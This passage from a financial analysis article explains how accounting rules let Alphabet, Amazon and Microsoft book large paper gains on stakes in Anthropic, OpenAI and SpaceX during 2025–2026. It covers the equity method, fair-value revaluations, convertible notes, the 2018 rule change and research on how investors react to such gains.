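| Smaller stake, listed shares | Every change in the share price | Alphabet and SpaceX |
| Smaller stake, unlisted shares | The change in value when a similar share changes hands | Alphabet and Anthropic in mid-2026 |
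| Convertible notes | Usually no gain until conversion or sale | Amazon and Anthropic |

### Control and influence

In March 2026 Alphabet bought the security company Wiz for $29.5 billion. According to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter, it now includes Wiz's results in those of Google Cloud, which accountants call full consolidation. If Wiz doubled in value, Alphabet would record no gain, and its profit would rise only as Wiz earned more. But $22.7 billion of the price was goodwill, the amount Alphabet paid beyond the value of Wiz's identifiable assets. If Wiz's value collapsed, Alphabet would have to write off some of that goodwill, which could greatly reduce its profit.

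An owner without most of the votes must also consolidate a company if it directs the company's main activities and bears a significant share of the gains or losses. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter states that Amazon does not meet these conditions for Anthropic or OpenAI, so it does not include their revenue and costs in its accounts.

An owner that has significant influence over a company but doesn't control it uses the equity method. It records the stake at cost, then adds its share of the company's profits and subtracts its share of the losses. Microsoft used this method for OpenAI, and owned about 27% of it after a restructuring in October 2025. If a start-up loses $10 billion, an owner of 27% reports a loss of $2.7 billion, even if investors have just doubled the start-up's valuation. Microsoft was in a similar position in the quarter to September 2025, when its stake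 in OpenAI reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion.

Funding rounds can still produce a profit under the equity method, by raising the start-up's net assets. Suppose an owner holds 30% of a start-up with net assets of $10 billion, so its share is $3 billion. New investors then put in $40 billion for 20% of the company. The owner's stake shrinks to 24%, but net assets grow to $50 billion, so its share of them rises to $12 billion and it reports a gain of $9 billion. OpenAI added $7.6 billion to Microsoft's net income in the last quarter of 2025, mainly because its restructuring produced a gain of this kind.

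The accounting method can also change operating income. Alphabet planned to give up just over half of its internet provider, GFiber, in late 2026 and use the equity method for the 49.99% it would keep. Until then, all of GFiber's revenue and costs count towards Alphabet's operating income. Afterwards, Alphabet will report only its share of GFiber's profit or loss, as part of non-operating income. If GFiber loses money, the change will raise Alphabet's operating income without any improvement in the business.

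### Smaller stakes

The owner of listed shares values them at the market price at the end of each quarter, and any change since the previous quarter goes into net income. For unlisted shares, the owner can either estimate a fair value or start from cost and adjust that figure when it observes a new price, as KPMG explains. Changes go into net income under both methods.

Alphabet initially records most of its unlisted shares at cost. It revalues them when an identical or similar share in the same company changes hands, or when it concludes that they are worth less than their recorded value. At the end of June 2026 it recorded these shares at $124.3 billion. They had cost $47.6 billion, and Alphabet had since raised their recorded value by $85.7 billion and lowered it by $9.1 billion. Most of the total was a stake in one private company that Alphabet didn't name, almost certainly Anthropic.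 Roytburg reported in April that Alphabet owned an estimated 14% of Anthropic.

This method can leave out-of-date values on the books. Alphabet revalued $87.9 billion of its unlisted shares in the second quarter, but the other $36.4 billion stayed at cost or at an earlier price. Falls in value may also take longer to appear than rises. A thriving start-up raises money often, and each round sets a new price, but a struggling one may put off raising money at a lower price. Until it does, any reduction in the recorded value depends on the investing company's judgement.

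### Amazon's convertible notes

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. It updates their value every quarter, but because the notes are legally debt, it records the gains in "accumulated other comprehensive income", a part of shareholders' equity on the balance sheet, and not in net income.

When some of the notes convert into shares, Amazon moves the gain on those notes into net income. It moved about $3.3 billion in early 2025 and $4.5 billion in early 2026. Amazon then accounts for the new shares under the rules for unlisted shares, so later funding rounds affect profit directly.

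At the end of March 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic shares at $32.0 billion and its remaining notes at $42.2 billion. The notes' value included $36.3 billion of gains that Amazon had not yet counted in net income. Amazon could therefore report a large gain in a later quarter even if Anthropic's value never rose again. For the same reason, Amazon and Alphabet could make the same amount of money on Anthropic and report it years apart.

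### The 2016 rule change

Before 2018, American companies could keep gains on many of the listed shares they owned out of net income until they sold them. They classed the shares as "available for sale" and recorded the gains in other comprehensive income, as CPA Academy's *Examining Recognition & Measurement of Financial Assets/Liabilities* describes. Unlisted shares generally stayed on the books at cost.

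In 2016, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, ended this treatment for shares with a rule called ASU 2016-01. Listed companies had to follow it from 2018.

PwC's *New Guidance on Recognition and Measurement to Impact Financial Instruments* gives the board's more specific reason. Shares have no maturity date, so apart from dividends, an owner gets money back mainly by selling them, and the current price is what matters. But an owner who holds a bond until it matures receives a fixed sum, whatever happens to the price in the meantime. The board left most of the rules for debt unchanged, so Amazon's notes still receive the older treatment.

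The old rule also let managers choose when to report a profit. A firm with two shareholdings, one up by $5 billion and the other down by $5 billion, could sell the first, keep the second and report a $5 billion gain, although it had made nothing overall.

Warren Buffett, who then ran the investment and insurance group Berkshire Hathaway, objected to the new rule in his letter to shareholders in February 2018. He accepted that gains on sales could already mislead people, according to The Acquirer's Multiple's *Warren Buffett* (2024), but thought the new rule would make the problem worse. Berkshire owned $170 billion of listed shares, whose value could easily move by $10 billion in a quarter. He predicted "wild and capricious swings" that would obscure the results of Berkshire's businesses and make its net income "useless" for analysis, as quoted in Intelligent Insurer's *Cuts to US taxes boost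 profits at Berkshire Hathaway as Buffett warns*.

CFA Institute (2018), a professional body for investment analysts, disagreed. It argued that Buffett bought shares for their total return, meaning price rises as well as dividends, so leaving out price changes would hide much of what he was trying to achieve. The institute also pointed out that the rule did not affect comprehensive income, a broader total that already included these gains.

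Choosing shares is a large part of Berkshire's business, so its gains and losses are some evidence of its managers' skill, at least over many years. This argument is weaker for Alphabet, whose main businesses are advertising and cloud computing. Buffett's objection is also stronger for unlisted stakes, because the shares he was worried about at least had a market price.

Under international accounting rules, a company that buys shares as a long-term investment can choose to keep later changes in their price out of profit, but it can't reverse that choice. A European firm with a stake just like Alphabet's could therefore report much steadier net income.

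### A 40% rise in profit with no new cash

Suppose a firm earns $10 billion in operating income every year, pays 21% tax and owns a small stake in an unlisted start-up. In the second year, a funding round raises the value of the stake from $1 billion to $5 billion. In the third year, another round lowers it to $2 billion.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
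| Value of the stake at year end | 1.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Unrealised gain or loss | 0 | +4.00 | −3.00 |
| Profit before tax | 10.00 | 14.00 | 7.00 |
| Tax at 21% | −2.10 | −2.94 | −1.47 |
| **Net income** | **7.90** | **11.06** | **5.53** |
| Cash received from the stake | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Net income rises by 40% in the second year, then halves in the third, while operating income doesn't change. As in the earlier chip example, the firm usually doesn't owe tax on the gain until it sells the stake.

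Reported profit depends as much on the legal form of the stake as on the funding round. If the firm held convertible notes instead of shares, its net income in the second year would stay at $7.9 billion. If it used the equity method for a 25% stake and the start-up lost $2 billion that year, net income would be about $7.5 billion, excluding any gain from new investors' money.

Now suppose the firm sells the stake for $2 billion in the fourth year. It finally receives cash, but reports no gain, because it has already counted the stake at $2 billion. Alphabet's accounts include a small real example. The shares it sold in the second quarter of 2026 had gained $490 million in value since it bought them, but only $278 million counted as a realised gain in that quarter, because it had reported the rest earlier.

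### Why a funding round gives a weaker price

A funding round involves few buyers. Suppose a start-up has 95 million shares, which last sold for $40 each. New investors pay $1 billion for 5 million new shares, or $200 each. A technology firm that already owns 10 million shares then raises the recorded value of its stake from $400 million to $2 billion. Its $1.6 billion gain is larger than the $1 billion the new investors paid.

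Stock exchanges also use the price of a few traded shares to value all the others. But on an exchange, owners who think the price is too high can sell, and other sceptics can bet against the shares. In a funding round, sceptics usually just decline to invest, so the price mostly reflects the views of the most enthusiastic investors.

New investors may also get better shares than earlier ones. They often receive preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back first if someone buys the start-up. If they pay $100 million for 10% of a company, its headline valuation is $1 billion. But if the company later sells for $100 million, they can take all of it, and the ordinary shareholders get nothing. An ordinary share is therefore worth less than a preferred one. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) examined 135 American start-ups with headline valuations of at least $1 billion and estimated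 that those valuations were on average 48% too high, because they were calculated as if every share were worth as much as the newest ones.

A company that revalues its stake is supposed to allow for such differences. Alphabet uses option-pricing models that account for the rights attached to the shares it holds, among other things. These adjustments should make the valuation more accurate, but they involve judgement, and outsiders can't easily check them.

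Investors may also do business with the start-up. Suppose a cloud provider pays $10 billion for shares worth $8 billion because the start-up also signs a computing contract worth $3 billion to the provider. The deal makes sense, but the provider has paid $2 billion more than the shares are worth, and it may then use that inflated price to revalue the shares it already owns. Amazon invested $15 billion in OpenAI in the same quarter that the two companies announced a $100 billion expansion of OpenAI's cloud contract. After that quarter, Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and amended its cloud agreement with that company as well. The cloud deals make the share prices harder to interpret, though they don't show that Amazon overpaid.

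The accountant Robert Willens told Roytburg it was interesting that such investors could "control or influence the value of one of their own assets". Roytburg goes further, writing that the more Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic, the more profit they can report. This is too strong, because buying more shares at the previous price creates no gain. The price has to rise, and a higher price is better evidence of Anthropic's value when outsiders agree to pay it. The Singaporean state fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue, neither of which sells cloud computing, led Anthropic's Series G round in February 2026, which contributed to Amazon's gain that quarter.

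A funding-round price has weaknesses, but it is usually more informative than the original cost. Amazon's Anthropic investment cost $8 billion, and few people would think it was still worth that amount in 2026.

### What changes when the company lists

Once a company lists on a stock exchange, its shares have a new price every trading day, so owners of small stakes no longer have to wait for a funding round to revalue them. Preferred shares also normally convert into ordinary ones, which removes most of the difficulty of valuing special rights. A listing doesn't automatically change the accounting for an owner that uses the equity method.

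The rocket company SpaceX listed in June 2026, when Alphabet already owned a large stake. After that, a fall in the market price could reduce Alphabet's reported profit without a private investor first agreeing to a lower price. SpaceX shares fell from $170.86 at the end of June to $150.86 at the end of September (Ehsan, 2026, *Alphabet's SpaceX Bet Wiped 55 Cents Off Its Earnings*). Alphabet had valued its restricted SpaceX shares at $94.1 billion in June, so the 11.7% fall would have cost it about $11 billion if it kept them all. It reported a net loss of $8.7 billion on all its shareholdings, so gains on other holdings probably offset part of the SpaceX loss.

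Profit can also depend heavily on the day the quarter ends. SpaceX shares closed at a record $211.39 on June 16, two weeks before the end of the second quarter. At that price, Alphabet's holding would have been worth about $116 billion, $22 billion more than the company recorded.

The owner of a stake also may not be able to sell it at the market price. Alphabet had agreed to short-term limits on selling $80.0 billion of the shares and to limits on selling the other $14.1 billion until the third quarter of 2027. Even without those limits, selling such a large stake quickly would probably push the price down.

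### Where to find the gains

The quickest check is to compare operating income with net income. If they diverge sharply, the explanation is often in the "Other income (expense), net" line. This line also includes items such as currency gains, so a reader needs the notes to the accounts to identify gains or losses from the stakes.

| Where to look | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Income statement | "Other income (expense), net" | "Other income (expense), net", within "Total non-operating income" |
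| Notes to the accounts | "Gain (loss) on equity securities, net" | "Upward adjustments relating to equity investments in private companies" |
| Gains on notes that convert | No separate line | "Reclassification adjustments for gains (losses) on available-for-sale debt securities, net" |
| Equity-method profit or loss | Within "Other income (expense), net" | A separate line below tax |
| Cash-flow statement, where the firm removes the gains | "Loss (gain) on debt and equity securities, net" | "Non-operating expense (income), net" |

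Amazon's gains on notes that haven't converted appear only in the statement of comprehensive income and on the balance sheet.

Earnings releases sometimes make these gains and losses easier to find. Amazon names Anthropic in the bullet point on net income when the gains are large. Alphabet gives the effect after tax and per share in a footnote. Fortune (2026) used that footnote to calculate that gains on shares provided $6.26 of Alphabet's $9.11 in earnings per share in the second quarter. But the footnote doesn't always identify the company responsible. Alphabet's third-quarter release didn't mention SpaceX, and investors learned from the finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, on the earnings call that it was the main cause of the loss.

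## How much of big tech's recent profit came from its stakes?

Stakes in other companies supplied about half of the net income that Alphabet and Amazon reported for the first nine months of 2026. All of the income from these stakes came in the first half of the year. In the third quarter, Alphabet's stakes lost money, and Amazon's earnings release listed no new gain.

The table gives the figures in billions of dollars, with estimates marked ≈.

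| Firm | Quarter | Stakes, before tax | Stakes, after tax | Net income | Net income without stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Q1 2025 | +9.8 | ≈ +7.6 | 34.5 | ≈ 26.9 |
| Alphabet | Q2 2025 | +1.3 | ≈ +1.0 | 28.2 | ≈ 27.2 |
| Alphabet | Q3 2025 | +10.7 | ≈ +8.4 | 35.0 | ≈ 26.6 |
| Alphabet | Q1 2026 | +36.9 | +28.7 | 62.6 | 33.9 |
| Alphabet | Q2 2026 | +99.0 | +77.1 | 112.2 | 35.1 |
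| Alphabet | Q3 2026 | −8.7 | −6.7 | 26.5 | 33.2 |
| Amazon | Q1 2025 | +3.3 | ≈ +2.6 | 17.1 | ≈ 14.5 |
| Amazon | Q3 2025 | +9.5 | ≈ +7.4 | 21.2 | ≈ 13.8 |
| Amazon | Q1 2026 | +16.8 | ≈ +13.1 | 30.3 | ≈ 17.2 |
| Amazon | Q2 2026 | +53.4 | ≈ +41.7 | ≈ 63 | ≈ 21 |
| Amazon | Q3 2026 | None named | – | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Microsoft | Q3 2025 | – | −3.1 | 27.7 | 30.8 |
| Microsoft | Q4 2025 | – | +7.6 | 38.5 | 30.9 |

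The estimates assume a 22% tax rate because Alphabet's after-tax figures for 2026 are about 78% of its pre-tax ones. Amazon's net income for the second quarter of 2026 is calculated from its earnings per share. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) attributes Amazon's $53.4 billion gain in other income primarily to Anthropic, so the Anthropic part may be slightly smaller. Microsoft reports the effect of its OpenAI stake after tax.

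Gains on shares are easy to confuse with total other income, which also includes interest and currency movements. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported $36.9 billion of gains on shares and $37.7 billion of other income (Alphabet, 2026). *Big Tech Distorts S&P 500 Earnings Picture* (Liyanage, 2026) gives the $37.7 billion as the gain on unlisted shares alone. The two figures differed by only about $0.8 billion that quarter, but by $2 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

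### Alphabet with and without its stakes

Alphabet's operating income grew at the same rate in each of the first three quarters of 2026, while its net income swung wildly.

| Growth on a year earlier | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | +30% | +30% | +30% |
| Net income | +81% | +298% | −24% |
| Net income without stakes | ≈ +26% | ≈ +29% | ≈ +25% |

In the second quarter, Alphabet earned $112.1 billion for its ordinary shareholders, or $9.11 a share. Gains on its stakes supplied $77.1 billion of that, or $6.26 a share. Its total earnings were more than three times the $2.88 a share that analysts had forecast, but without the gains it earned $2.85, slightly less than the forecast.

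In the third quarter, losses on shares reduced Alphabet's profit instead. EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026) reports that other income fell from a $12.8 billion gain a year earlier to an $8.2 billion loss. According to Ehsan, the loss on shares cut Alphabet's tax by $1.9 billion, so it reduced net income by only $6.7 billion.

The $3.5 billion European fine of a year earlier also inflates that quarter's growth in operating income, because it lowered the figure used for comparison. Alphabet (2025) reported that operating income grew 9% in that earlier quarter, or 22% without the fine. Excluding that fine and the newer ones in 2026, operating income growth in the third quarter of 2026 falls from 30% to about 20%. If none of the fines was tax-deductible, net income without stakes grew by about 14% instead of 25%, which is still healthy but well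 below the headline growth in operating income.

The gains brought in almost no cash. Alphabet reported $174.8 billion of net income for the first half of 2026, but its operations generated $84.9 billion of cash. Capital expenditure used $80.6 billion of that, leaving $4.3 billion of free cash flow. Most of the tax on the gains was also deferred, as was about two-thirds of the $41.4 billion of total tax that Alphabet recorded.

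The gains were still real, because shareholders owned stakes worth far more than in January. At the end of June, Alphabet's SpaceX shares and its unlisted stakes had a combined recorded value of $218 billion, more than its capex plan for the year.

### SpaceX or Anthropic?

Alphabet attributes the $99 billion gain in its record quarter mainly to SpaceX and an unnamed private company, almost certainly Anthropic. Press accounts differ on the source. Ortutay's (2026) headline, *Alphabet's SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates*, mentions only SpaceX. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter*, names both companies and says the split is unclear.

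Alphabet's filing splits the gain into $77.4 billion on unlisted shares, $21.4 billion on listed and other shares, and $0.3 billion on shares it sold. These figures allow only a rough estimate, because SpaceX was unlisted until June and some of the gain on it probably falls under unlisted shares.

Alphabet still held $87.9 billion of unlisted shares that it had revalued during the quarter. Roytburg says Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion to $965 billion. If all of those shares were Anthropic's and their price rose in proportion, they would have been worth about $32 billion before and gained about $56 billion. That gain is probably too high, because part of the increase in Anthropic's valuation was new investors' money. SpaceX and smaller holdings therefore probably contributed at least $43 billion.

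A large part of Alphabet's gains came from SpaceX, a rocket company it first invested in long before the AI boom, although critics often attribute big tech's gains to AI companies investing in one another. Roytburg also notes that Bloomberg attributed an $8 billion gain in early 2025 to SpaceX.

### Was it more than half of Amazon's profit?

Amazon's $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic was less than half of its pre-tax income for the first quarter, although Roytburg wrote in April 2026 that it was "more than half of Amazon's pre-tax income." Amazon's operating income was $23.9 billion, so the gain was about 41% of the $40.7 billion total. Interest and other items would change the percentage slightly, but Roytburg's figure would be right only if they had reduced pre-tax income by more than $7 billion.

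The mistake probably came from comparing the gain with Amazon's net income of $30.3 billion. The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years was half-built on a $16.8 billion paper* (2026) makes that comparison explicitly and also puts the gain at more than half of net income. But the $16.8 billion is a pre-tax figure, so it can't be compared directly with net income, which is after tax. After tax, the gain was about $13 billion, or 43% of net income.

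About $4.5 billion of the gain came from the converted notes, and the other $12.3 billion or so came from later increases in the value of Amazon's Anthropic shares.

The second quarter is a better example of the critics' point. Amazon reported $5.75 a share against a forecast of $1.82, and about two-thirds of its net income came from the investment gain. Without that gain, Amazon would have earned roughly $1.95 a share, still above the forecast.

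In the third quarter, Amazon's operating income rose 61% while its net income fell 2%. Amazon attributes the fall primarily to a $9.5 billion gain that had raised net income a year earlier. Excluding the unusual costs of 2025, operating income grew about 29%.

### Microsoft and Nvidia

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI accounted for nearly all of the 39% rise in its reported net income between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, from $27.7 billion to $38.5 billion. Without OpenAI, net income rose from $30.8 billion to $30.9 billion. Microsoft publishes both versions, so investors don't have to search the notes for the difference.

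The chipmaker Nvidia also owns shares in AI companies, but they accounted for a smaller part of its profit in 2025 because its own business is so profitable. Its other income, mostly gains on shares, was $2.2 billion in the quarter to July, about 7% of pre-tax profit, and $1.4 billion in the quarter to October, about 4%.

### The effect on the S&P 500

The gains at Alphabet and Amazon were large enough to change the apparent profit growth of the whole American stock market. The financial data company FactSet calculates a "blended" profit growth rate for the S&P 500 by combining published results with forecasts for companies that haven't reported yet. At the end of June 2026, the rate for the second quarter was 23.1%.

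The rate rose to 37.9% after Alphabet reported, or 25.9% without Alphabet (FactSet). After Amazon also reported, it was 47.4%, or 28.8% without the two companies (FactSet). By late August it had reached 51%, or 32.6% without them (Fortune, 2026).

These calculations remove all of Alphabet's and Amazon's profits, including those from advertising, retail and cloud. Removing only the gains is a fairer test but gives nearly the same result. FactSet's final two growth rates imply that the index's companies earned roughly $620 billion a year earlier. A 51% increase would take that to about $930 billion. Subtracting $119 billion of after-tax gains leaves about $810 billion, an increase of about 32%.

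Analysts knew such gains were possible. Dhillon (2026), of LSEG, another financial data company, listed them as an item to watch in *Magnificent-7 Earnings Preview (26Q2)* before most of the results came out. LSEG was then forecasting growth of 26.0%. But analysts rarely try to predict the size of the gains, so comparing their forecasts with profits that include the gains makes companies seem to have done far better than expected. FactSet includes the gains because most of the analysts who send it forecasts for these two firms use the official profit measure.

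The same problem occurred on a smaller scale in the first quarter of 2026. Liyanage reports that Goldman Sachs put underlying earnings growth at about 16%, compared with a headline rate of 25%.

Paper gains don't seem to explain all of the profit growth in the second quarter. Even the lower figure, 32.6%, would be the fastest growth since the third quarter of 2021, according to Fortune. Many companies with no stake in Anthropic or SpaceX also earned much more than a year earlier.

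However, leaving out gains on stakes doesn't remove the AI boom from the index's profits, because AI spending raises them too. When Alphabet buys $6 billion of chips, the chipmaker counts the whole sale as revenue at once, but Alphabet spreads the cost over about six years. If the chips cost $2 billion to make, the two companies' combined profit rises by $3 billion in the first year, even if Alphabet earns nothing from them. Nvidia benefits most clearly. Before the second-quarter results, Dhillon expected it to provide nearly 65% of the earnings growth of the seven largest technology firms.

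### Investing in a customer

Critics are particularly suspicious of stakes in companies that are also customers. A simple example shows how the same money can appear in a firm's accounts twice:

1. A cloud provider pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI developer. It has swapped cash for shares, so it reports no profit.
2. The developer spends $6 billion of the money on the provider's computing services. They cost the provider $3.7 billion in cash to supply, so its operating income rises by $2.3 billion.
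3. Outside investors then buy shares in the developer at a price 50% higher. The provider's stake is now worth $15 billion, and it reports a non-operating gain of $5 billion.

The provider reported $7.3 billion of pre-tax profit, yet it has $7.7 billion less cash than it started with. The investment will have been excellent if the developer succeeds, but if the developer fails, the provider will have paid for its own sales growth and have to write off the stake. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent suffered similar losses around 2000, when customers they had lent money to couldn't repay it.

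In several real deals, a tech company invests in an AI company that also agrees to buy computing from it. Roytburg reports that Alphabet has invested $13.3 billion in Anthropic and may invest up to $30 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to rent enough of Google Cloud's computing power to use five gigawatts or more of electricity, about what five nuclear reactors produce. Alphabet's filing lists $20 billion of future funding for a private company, conditional on that company meeting operational and financial targets by 2030. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed in turn to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

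Amazon replied that its investment in Anthropic is separate from their commercial relationship. That is true of the accounts but less convincing as a description of the business, because investing in a customer at least makes it easier for the customer to pay. According to Roytburg, Anthropic's promise to buy capacity from Google was part of the same arrangement as Google's investment, and Amazon has also announced investments and cloud deals together.

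A better defence is that Anthropic now has plenty of money from its own customers. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its operating loss was $567 million, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Revenue therefore covered 97% of its operating costs of about $17.6 billion. Anthropic's customers could be overspending on AI, but the money wasn't simply passing back and forth between Anthropic and its investors.

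Those figures also put a limit on how much of the cloud firms' revenue could have come from Anthropic, which neither Amazon nor Alphabet publishes. If Anthropic had spent every dollar of its operating costs at AWS and Google Cloud, it would have provided 23% of their combined revenue of $76.7 billion. The true share must be well below that, since Anthropic also pays staff and other suppliers. (Chips that Anthropic buys outright could add to it, but Alphabet expects to record most of its revenue from selling AI chip systems in 2027.)

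Anthropic could matter more for growth. The two cloud businesses added about $28.5 billion of quarterly revenue in a year, and Anthropic could have provided up to about 60% of that under the same extreme assumption. Even half that share would mean that one partly owned customer provided a large part of the growth investors admire.

Signed contracts depend more heavily on such customers. In January, for example, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's backlog. AWS had a backlog of $578 billion at the end of September, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). OpenAI's $100 billion contract expansion would be about 17% of that if AWS had yet to deliver any of it. Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals nearly half of the combined backlogs of Microsoft, Alphabet and AWS, though some of the money will go to other suppliers.

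It is also about 13 times Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic can pay for the computing it uses now, but to pay for what it has promised to buy, it must keep growing very quickly or raise much more money. The critics' worry about circular deals therefore applies considerably more to the backlogs than to today's cloud revenue.

### Anthropic's listing and the next results

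Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each and raising about $81 billion. The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The shares fell below $83 within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45% above that price (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026).

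The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, well above the $965 billion valuation behind the second-quarter gains. This is evidence against the suspicion that Amazon and Alphabet had inflated Anthropic's value, because thousands of outside investors were willing to pay more. Those investors could also be too optimistic.

Alphabet will probably report another very large gain for the fourth quarter. Anthropic's offer price was about 47% above the price implied by its $965 billion valuation, after allowing for the $81 billion of new money, and its December 4 price was roughly double that implied price. If Alphabet's $87.9 billion of revalued shares were all in Anthropic, its pre-tax gain would be about $40 billion at the offer price and $100 billion at the December 4 price. Alphabet's third-quarter results can have included little of this gain, because its total loss on shares was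 only about $2 billion smaller than its estimated loss on SpaceX.

Amazon's gain could be even larger because, at the end of March, it had $36.3 billion of gains on its convertible notes that it had not yet counted in net income. Most of the notes had probably still not converted by the end of June. Amazon's $32.0 billion of Anthropic shares would have gained up to $56 billion if they had followed Anthropic's valuation, enough to explain all of the $53.4 billion that Amazon reported. Anthropic's accounts also suggest that some notes were still outstanding after June, since its $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes.

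Notes issued by start-ups often convert into ordinary shares when the company lists. If the notes Amazon holds did so, Amazon will move all the accumulated gains on them into net income at once. The notes were worth $42.2 billion in March, and if they rose in line with the shares, the gains not yet included in net income had reached around $100 billion by the end of June. Amazon would also add the rise since then in the value of the shares it already held. Its net income for the fourth quarter could exceed Alphabet's record of $112 billion, though it normally earns about $20 billion a quarter without such gains. If the notes didn't convert, the gain will be much smaller.

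Anthropic's share price will now affect both firms' profits every quarter, as SpaceX's already does at Alphabet. At the December 4 price, Alphabet's stake in Anthropic would be worth up to about $190 billion. A 10% fall in that price would cut Alphabet's net income by about $15 billion, or nearly half of its third-quarter earnings excluding its stakes.

Large gains on stakes also make the following year look worse. Suppose Alphabet's operating business does as well in the second quarter of 2027 as it did a year earlier, and its net income without stakes grows by 30% to about $46 billion. Unless its stakes produce another large gain, its total net income will still fall by almost 60%.

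## Do investors treat gains on stakes as if they were operating profit?

Investors in the largest technology firms mostly don't seem to treat gains on stakes as operating profit. Alphabet's market value fell after it reported results in July 2026, whereas it would have risen by more than $2 trillion if investors had treated the gains that way. The evidence that investors confuse the two is stronger for insurance companies that few analysts follow.

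### What a dollar of profit is worth

A dollar of profit is worth more to shareholders if it is likely to recur. Economists call this tendency earnings persistence. They measure it as the share of an unexpected rise in profit that remains a year later. If persistence is φ (phi) and investors require a return of r, an extra dollar of profit this year adds this much to a firm's value:

value of $1 = 1 + φ/(1 + r) + φ²/(1 + r)² + … = (1 + r)/(1 + r − φ)

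At a required return of 9%, a dollar that recurs every year is worth about $12. A dollar with a persistence of 0.8 is worth about $3.80, and a dollar that never recurs is worth $1.

A gain on a stake is close to the last case. The stake may rise again next year, but this year's rise is little reason to expect it. Each dollar of gain may even be worth less than a dollar, because the owner will probably owe tax when it sells the stake.

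The share price also shouldn't move when a firm reports a gain that investors already know about. Anyone could look up SpaceX's share price before Alphabet published its results.

Early research suggests that investors consider how long changes in profit are likely to last. Kormendi and Lipe found in *Earnings Innovations, Earnings Persistence, and Stock Returns* (1987) that share prices responded more to profit surprises at firms where such surprises tended to last. In *The Information Contained in the Components of Earnings* (1986), Lipe split profit into six parts, including gross profit, depreciation and interest, and found that prices reacted more strongly to the more persistent parts.

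### Profit that fades faster than investors expect

Investors can recognise that some kinds of profit last longer than others and still misjudge by how much. Sloan (1996), in *Do Stock Prices Fully Reflect Information in Accruals and Cash Flows*, studied 40,679 yearly results from American firms between 1962 and 1991. He divided each firm's operating income into cash and accruals, the part that comes from accounting entries such as sales that customers haven't yet paid for.

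An extra $100 of profit from cash was typically followed by $85.50 of extra profit the next year, compared with $76.50 for an extra $100 from accruals. Share prices moved as if investors expected about $83 from cash and $91 from accruals, so investors seemed to believe, wrongly, that profit from accruals was the more lasting of the two. In a version of the test that limited the influence of extreme results, investors recognised only part of the difference.

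Each year Sloan ranked firms by their accruals and compared the lowest tenth with the highest. The low-accrual firms' shares returned 10.4 percentage points more over the next year, after adjustment for firm size, and did better in 28 of the 30 years. As with Polk and Sapienza's results, some of the gap could exist because investors required different returns from the two groups.

Sloan's measure of profit leaves out non-operating income, so it can't show how investors treat gains on stakes. *Core earnings* (Rouen, So and Wang, 2021) is more relevant. It uses more than 60,000 annual reports from 1998 to 2017, in which the research firm New Constructs had identified items unrelated to a company's main business or unlikely to recur. These items, which included investment gains, legal costs and restructuring charges, averaged 19% of net income.

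About half of these items appeared outside the income statement, for example in footnotes. When the items made profit look better than the underlying business, analysts tended to cut their forecasts over the next 12 months and the shares tended to do worse. The effect was largest for items in footnotes. In an earlier draft of the paper, according to Alpha Architect (2019), buying firms with understated profits and betting against firms with overstated ones earned an abnormal return of 7–10% a year.

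These results cover many kinds of one-off item, and most are much less conspicuous than a $99 billion gain at one of the world's most closely watched companies.

### Insurers after the 2018 rule change

The 2018 accounting change provides a more direct test. Insurers own many listed shares and already disclosed their unrealised gains and losses on them. The new rule moved these figures into net income without giving investors much new information.

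Amornsiripanitch, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Net Income Measurement, Investor Inattention, and Firm Decisions*, examined American insurers' results from 2015 to the third quarter of 2020. Before the change, share prices showed no clear response to these gains when results came out. Afterwards, a gain equal to 1% of an insurer's share price was associated with an abnormal return of about 0.7% over three days, after allowing for surprises in core profit.

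The researchers used bonds as a check. The rule didn't change how insurers report unrealised gains on bonds, and investors' response to those gains didn't change. The new response to gains on shares was weaker at insurers covered by more analysts, who usually leave such gains out of their profit forecasts. Both findings suggest that some investors reacted to the net income figure without looking at what was in it.

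But investors did not value the gains like operating profit. Across the study's tests, a gain worth 1% of the share price raised that price by 0.7–1.2%, or roughly a dollar for each dollar gained. If investors had expected the gains to recur every year, the price should have risen many times more. If they made a mistake, it was reacting to a gain they could have estimated weeks earlier, since an insurer's shareholdings mostly rise and fall with the stock market.

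It is also unclear whether investors overreacted. An overreaction should eventually reverse, but the gap in returns between insurers with the largest gains and those with the largest losses grew from 4.6 percentage points after ten trading days to almost 7 after 40. The period after the rule change covers only 11 quarters, including the market crash of early 2020, when insurers with large losses on shares may have had other problems.

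Yang's *Essay on Capital Market Reactions to a New Accounting Standard Update* found that insurers' share prices responded less to their total earnings after the change, while perceived risk and the accuracy of analysts' forecasts stayed about the same. We would expect this if investors understood that net income had become a less reliable guide to the future. The two studies are compatible, because investors could give less weight to each dollar of total profit while starting to react to a part of it they previously ignored.

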